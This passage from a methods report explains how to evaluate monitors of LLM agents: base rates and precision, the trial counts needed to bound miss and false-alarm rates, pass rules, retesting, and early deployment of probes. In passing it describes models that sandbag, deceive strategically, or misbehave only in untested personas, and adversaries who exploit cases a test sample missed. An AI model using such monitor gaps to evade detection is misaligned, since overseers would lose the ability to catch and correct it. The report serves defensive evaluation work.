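The formula assumes that the error rates will be the same in real use as in the test, which depends on the harmless cases being similar. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 87.9% that would raise 12.2 false alarms for every correct one if 2% of runs were attacks. The detector flagged difficult harmless runs more often than ordinary ones, so its precision depended on the number of difficult runs as well as the number of attacks.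 A report that gives precision should therefore describe the harmless cases used to calculate it.

One way to make the alarms manageable is to add a second monitor and act only when both raise an alarm. If the second monitor had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, this would cut the false alarms from 10,000 to about 100 and the correct detections from nine to about eight. Real monitors share some of their mistakes, so the benefit would be smaller.

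The operator can also monitor only the actions that could do serious harm, where the share of harmful cases is likely to be higher. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes this point about fraud, where a bank might accept more false alarms before a large transfer than on routine calls. In its worked example, a defence stops 90% of attacks and wrongly intervenes in 1% of harmless interactions. The defence's precision, the share of its interventions that stop real attacks, is 8.3% if one interaction in 1,000 is an attack and 47.6% if one in 100 is.

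### How many cases are enough

If a monitor misses a share *p* of harmful cases, the chance that it misses none in *n* independent trials is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a miss rate of 1% and 300 trials, this is 4.9%. A monitor with a miss rate of 1% or more would therefore get through 300 trials without a miss less than 5% of the time, so a clean run shows with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. The same formula gives the number of trials needed for other limits, provided there are no misses at all:

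| Miss rate to rule out | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A single miss raises the requirement for the 1% limit from 299 trials to 473.

The same calculation applies to false alarms. At the strictest threshold in the sabotage study, the auditors flagged none of the 49 honest assignments, but their actual false positive rate could still have been as high as 6%. On one benchmark, Gao had only 23 harmless cases for setting the threshold, too few to guarantee even a 10% limit on the false positive rate. The procedure therefore set no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms, which Gao reports as an abstention rather than a false positive rate of zero.

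Cutting the false alarms in the million-action example from 10,000 to about ten would require a false positive rate of 0.001%. Confirming that rate would require testing the monitor on about 300,000 harmless cases without a single alarm. A large operator could collect that many from ordinary traffic, but would have to check that they were harmless. Even 300 confirmed cases of strategic deception would be hard to collect.

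The trials must also be independent. 300 rewordings of ten attacks are closer to ten trials than to 300, and ten trials without a miss rule out only miss rates above 26%. Similarly, if ten testing teams all fail to beat a monitor, as many as a quarter of comparable teams might still succeed.

These limits apply only to cases like those in the sample. An adversary looks for cases the sample left out, so the clean run of 300 is almost no evidence of how the monitor would perform against someone who has found one. Results from adaptive testers therefore belong in a separate part of the report, along with the time and number of attempts each success took.

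### The pass rule

The testers and developers should agree on the pass rule before anyone sees a result. The rule needs a minimum detection rate, a maximum false positive rate and a minimum number of cases of each kind. For the adaptive part of the test, it could limit the number of serious evasions allowed within the testers' budget. It should also cover what happens if the evidence is insufficient, because otherwise people will be tempted to treat that as a pass.

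Taylor and colleagues required the blue team to give every underperforming model at least a 90% probability of underperforming, give every harmless model at most 50%, and supply evidence that the referee could follow. Gao required a detection rate of at least 80% at both the 5% and the 10% settings, and none of the four monitoring tasks met the full standard for an alarm. One task had 38 positive cases instead of the planned 40. Gao called the evidence insufficient rather than add two more cases, because someone who can extend a test after seeing the results can stop when the results look good.

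An overall false positive rate can hide a much higher rate on one kind of task. On that benchmark, a text-based monitor had a false positive rate of 2.7% overall at the 5% setting but 14.3% on tasks in the messaging program Slack. If the operator needs a limit for every group of users or tasks, the pass rule has to state it, and the test needs enough cases from each group to check it.

### How long to test, and when to retest

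The limit on testing effort should reflect how much effort a real adversary could make, so it will vary between monitors. For automated attacks, it should count attempts and computing as well as people's time. In Anthropic's bounty programme, the one serious weakness took 30 hours to discover, so a 20-hour test might have missed it. If testers are still finding new weaknesses near the end of a test, the test was too short to show how many remain.

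A test result applies only to the model version, monitor version and threshold that were tested. The monitor needs a new test if any of these changes or if the model is trained on the monitor's scores. New tools, new kinds of customer and newly published attacks can also make an old result irrelevant. Gao notes that the statistical guarantee behind a threshold does not extend to a series of redeployments. After a small change, the operator might only need to check the threshold on new harmless traffic and rerun the known harmful cases. After a large change, the adaptive testers should test the monitor again.

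Repeated testing makes a lucky pass more likely. A monitor with a 1% miss rate has a 4.9% chance of missing nothing in 300 trials. If a developer submits 20 versions with that same miss rate, each tested on 300 new trials, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. Testers should therefore report every attempt, and either limit the number of attempts or make the passing rule stricter with each one.

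### Which uses the evidence justifies

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is that a detector will be one of several tools for finding trouble, and it can be useful for this even if it responds to misbehaviour in general rather than to lies. The strong hope is that it will support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with probability at least 95%". They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one well out of reach of current methods.

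In practice, there are several steps between the two:

| Evidence | Use it can justify |
|---|---|
| Good AUROC on held-back cases | Choosing which transcripts people read first |
| Tested threshold, with enough harmless and harmful cases | Sending flagged cases to a second check |
| Few successes by informed testers over several rounds | Blocking actions, as one safeguard among several |
| Reliable detection of confirmed strategic deception | Claims about what a model believes or intends |

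How much evidence a monitor needs also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A reviewer who reads the wrong transcript loses a few minutes, but a developer who withdraws a model because of a false alarm may lose far more. Smith and colleagues argue that a developer needs evidence that a detector works before taking a step as costly as pausing deployment because of it, especially if the model's behaviour gives no other sign of trouble. Anyone who wants to release a model because a monitor raised no alarm needs equally strong evidence that the monitor works.

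### Using a monitor early

Waiting for a complete test would leave some risky models with little monitoring. Hollinsworth and colleagues strongly recommend using probes now on any potentially dangerous model, such as one with strong hacking abilities. On their largest Qwen model, at a 1% false positive rate, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more harmful steps than a text monitor that cost far more to run. They warn that false alarms may be a problem in real use, and that a probe may find nothing before release if the model misbehaves only in a persona that the test does not bring out.

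A probe that only logs its scores can do little damage while it is still unproven. It gives the operator real harmless traffic for setting the threshold and a log to search when someone reports an incident. OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents' text suggests how this might work. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, it covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alarms, many of them from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. It also flagged every case that employees had reported separately. Comparing alarms with employee reports is a useful check, but it can reveal only the misses that somebody noticed.

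The benefit of adding an untested monitor depends on keeping the other safeguards as strict as they were. If the monitor catches one harmful action in three, adding it to existing checks can only increase the number caught. But if the operator responds to having a monitor by halving the number of transcripts people review, overall protection could get worse, and the alarm count wouldn't show it.
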